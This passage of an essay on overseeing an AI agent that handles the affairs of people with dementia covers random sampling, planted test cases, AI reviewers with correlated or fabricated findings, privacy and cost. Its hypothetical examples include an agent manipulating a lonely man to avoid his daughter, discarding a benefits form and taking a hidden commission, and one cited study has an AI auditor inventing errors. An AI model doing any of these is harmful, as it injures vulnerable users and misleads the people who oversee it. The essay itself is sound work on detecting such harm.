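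People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a laboratory study in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone who has read 90 harmless files may likewise stop looking closely at the next one.

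Planted cases can also reduce this problem, because reviewers who expect to find something look harder. Airports project pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, tell screeners immediately when they have spotted one, and send those who miss too many for retraining. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students searching for a rare letter T among many Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with a known target and told them afterwards where it was.

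The improvement seemed to depend on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When the students searched for two different letters, they improved most on the one researchers had planted more often. An auditor who sees only planted thefts may therefore get better at spotting theft but not at spotting a lost benefit. The invented files should include many kinds of harm, and whoever writes them should keep adding new kinds from relatives' complaints and staff reports. Even then, a good score shows only that reviewers recognise the kinds of harm someone thought to plant.

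Having a second person read each file is another way to catch more harm. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. But for detecting a pattern among the 10,000 users, reading more files is better than reading the same ones twice. Two reviewers who each independently recognise half the harm would together recognise 75%, so if both read the same 300 files, they would have a 90% chance of finding a harm present in 1% of files. Reading 600 files once each takes the same amount of work and gives a 95% chance. A second reader is more useful for checking whether a suspicion is correct.

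The fault can also be planted in an AI system instead of a file. *AuditBench* (2026) gave AI models particular bad behaviours and had auditors who didn't know what these were try to find them. The outside body could do the same with a copy of the dementia agent that serves only invented clients. This would test the whole audit, including whether the log recorded the right things, without putting a real person's benefits at risk.

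### How an AI agent differs from a guardian

An AI company can log everything its agent reads, writes and pays, whereas a court can't replay a guardian's private conversations with the person in his care. So although courts have a poor record of detecting abuse from guardians' own accounts, that record is a bad guide to how well routine audits of AI agents could work. Even Minnesota's auditors have to get receipts and bank statements from each conservator, while an AI company could supply its logs in seconds.

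One discovery can also help far more people, as it did in Arkansas. When a reviewer finds one discarded renewal form, the company can search for every similar one the same day.

A bad update to an AI system can harm all 10,000 users within days, whereas a dishonest guardian can harm only his own clients. Quarterly samples would easily detect such a fault, but perhaps not until three months after the update. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

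Random samples are least likely to catch slow harm to one person. If the agent gradually persuaded one lonely man to stop seeing his daughter, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including him, and a reviewer who read only three months of his messages might see nothing strange. Brundage and colleagues note that current assessments usually look for harm in single uses of a system rather than over long periods. Letting his daughter request a review of his whole message history would probably protect this man better than a larger sample.

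An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 files, but tests with planted errors have given very uneven results:

- In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on scientific papers, the weakest systems found less than 3% of the inserted errors. The best found about 84% of one broad type.
- In *PRISM* (2026), one AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws in papers, compared with 31% for human reviewers. At least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were not real, and for another AI reviewer the figure was 16.2%.
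- In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of the planted errors when it read one document at a time and 2.8% when it read large batches. It also reported absurd errors that weren't in any document, including a "telepathic squirrel".

An AI reviewer should therefore read the users' files one at a time, and ordinary software should check that every passage the reviewer quotes appears in the file. Newer models may do better, and testing them on planted cases would show whether they do.

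The more serious difficulty is that AI reviewers tend to repeat their mistakes. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor examined each of 24 medical prediction models three times. Each model had a planted flaw, and the auditor found it in 69 of 72 attempts. All three failures were on the same model, so repeating the audit caught no flaws that the first attempt had missed.

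Using different AI systems helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were individually accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that this is worth gives:

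10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The 78% chance of discovery assumed that a reviewer who misses the harm in one file might still recognise it in the next. If an AI reviewer instead always recognises half of all kinds of fault and never recognises the other half, there is a 50% chance that it can recognise a discarded form at all. Reviewing 300 files then gives about a 48% chance of discovery (half of 95%), and reviewing all 10,000 raises it only to 50%.

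The reviewer is most likely to repeat the agent's error if both run on the same model, because whatever led the agent to mistake the form for an advertisement may also mislead the reviewer. People should therefore read some of the files the AI reviewer passed as harmless. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share, and the planted cases could serve as that set.

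### People who have not been born

Some decisions by AI agents will also affect people who don't exist yet. Suppose one of the 10,000 users has put her savings into a trust for her descendants, and the agent invests it. Her unborn great-grandchildren can't object if the trust pays out too much now, and their future parents may welcome the money.

Courts can appoint someone to represent unborn beneficiaries in disputes over trusts. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who reviews what public bodies do and makes recommendations but can't overrule them. Representatives like these could stand in for relatives if they were told about important decisions and had standing to challenge them. Instead of a bank's records, later reviewers could use forecasts that the company deposited with an archive when it made each decision, and compare them with what happened.

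Random case reviews would find little, because most of the harm has not happened yet. Planted cases could work better. Reviewers could give the agent an invented trust that would run out in 30 years at the current rate of spending, and check whether the agent warned anyone. This is speculative, and someone representing future people may also misjudge what they will want, since they are not there to correct the mistake.

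### Privacy, cost and false alarms

The audit requires strangers to read the letters and bank statements of people with dementia, many of whom can't agree to it. With 300 reviews a quarter, reviewers would see the records of up to 12% of users each year. They could work in a secure room with names removed, but they would still be reading private letters.

An easy opt-out would be dangerous if relatives could use it, since abusive relatives would have the most reason to do so. Medda and Gong point out that in England and Wales a person's ability to decide depends on the decision and can vary over time, so a diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself mean that someone can't decide whether to opt out. The company should ask people themselves, when they are thinking clearly if possible, and reviewers should respect a refusal once they have confirmed it with the person in private.

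Named outsiders raise a different privacy problem, because a woman may not want her brother to know what she buys. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), which explores agent design for adults with and without cognitive impairment, considers scenarios in which an agent refuses to answer relatives' questions about an older person's behaviour. A notice can avoid much of this conflict by telling the brother only what he needs to know, such as that his sister's disability benefit has stopped, and leaving out what she buys.

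The cost looks manageable. If each review took eight hours, as Minnesota's audits did, 1,200 reviews a year would take five to six full-time staff. At $100,000 each, they would cost a service with 10,000 users about $53 per user. The sample needed to detect a harm affecting 1% of users hardly changes with the size of the service, so a company with a million users would pay about 53 cents per user. But 1% of a million is 10,000 people, so the public body should probably insist on a larger sample that can detect rarer harm.

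Meletis and colleagues describe a way to decide how much checking is worthwhile by adding the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of what it misses. If each of the 100 people in the example lost $700 a month in benefits, a fault that lasted a year would cost them $840,000, compared with about $530,000 for the audits. The audits wouldn't prevent all of that loss, and in many years there would be no such fault. On the other hand, the $840,000 doesn't include the harm from any evictions.

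False alarms will outnumber discoveries. If reviewers wrongly suspect harm in 3% of the harmless files, a sample of 300 produces about nine false alarms and one or two real discoveries. An AI reviewer with the same error rates would produce almost 300 false alarms across all 10,000 files. Vets retest positives, and Meletis and colleagues explain that false positives can usually be left out of the calculations because somebody investigates each one until it is confirmed or dismissed. A suspicion about the AI agent should likewise lead first to a phone call to the benefits office, because freezing a woman's account over a false alarm could leave her without heating.

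### Whether outsiders add anything

An outside body can become too friendly with the companies it checks. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, but such a body could be captured too. Random assignment and planted cases depend less on anyone's integrity, because a reviewer who ignores 30 of 40 planted harms scores poorly whatever their motives. But planted cases work only if the company can't identify them.

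State assessors might not want to discover problems that the state itself caused. Arkansas, for example, used a faulty algorithm to allot home care, and state agencies kept foster children's benefits as a matter of policy. If a state ran the dementia agent, the agent's reviewers should answer to someone outside the agency running it, such as the legislature's auditor.

Badly designed audits can also give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If reviewers checked the dementia agent only against its maker's own rules, they would approve the commission from the home-care firm whenever the rules allowed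 it.

Most of the budget should probably go to routine audit. Someone who accepts the points above might still argue that all of it should, because the logs are complete, the reviewers are independent, and relatives complain for bad reasons as well as good ones. This argument is much stronger for AI than for guardianship.

Outsiders cost little, however, and are good at noticing different things from auditors. Suppose 60 of the 100 people who lost their benefits have a relative who receives notices, and each relative has a one in ten chance of noticing the loss and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^60, or more than 99%, compared with 78% for the audit. Relatives might have almost no chance of detecting the home-care commission, because the payments would continue as normal and the carer would still arrive each morning, but a reviewer who checked where the money went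 could find it.
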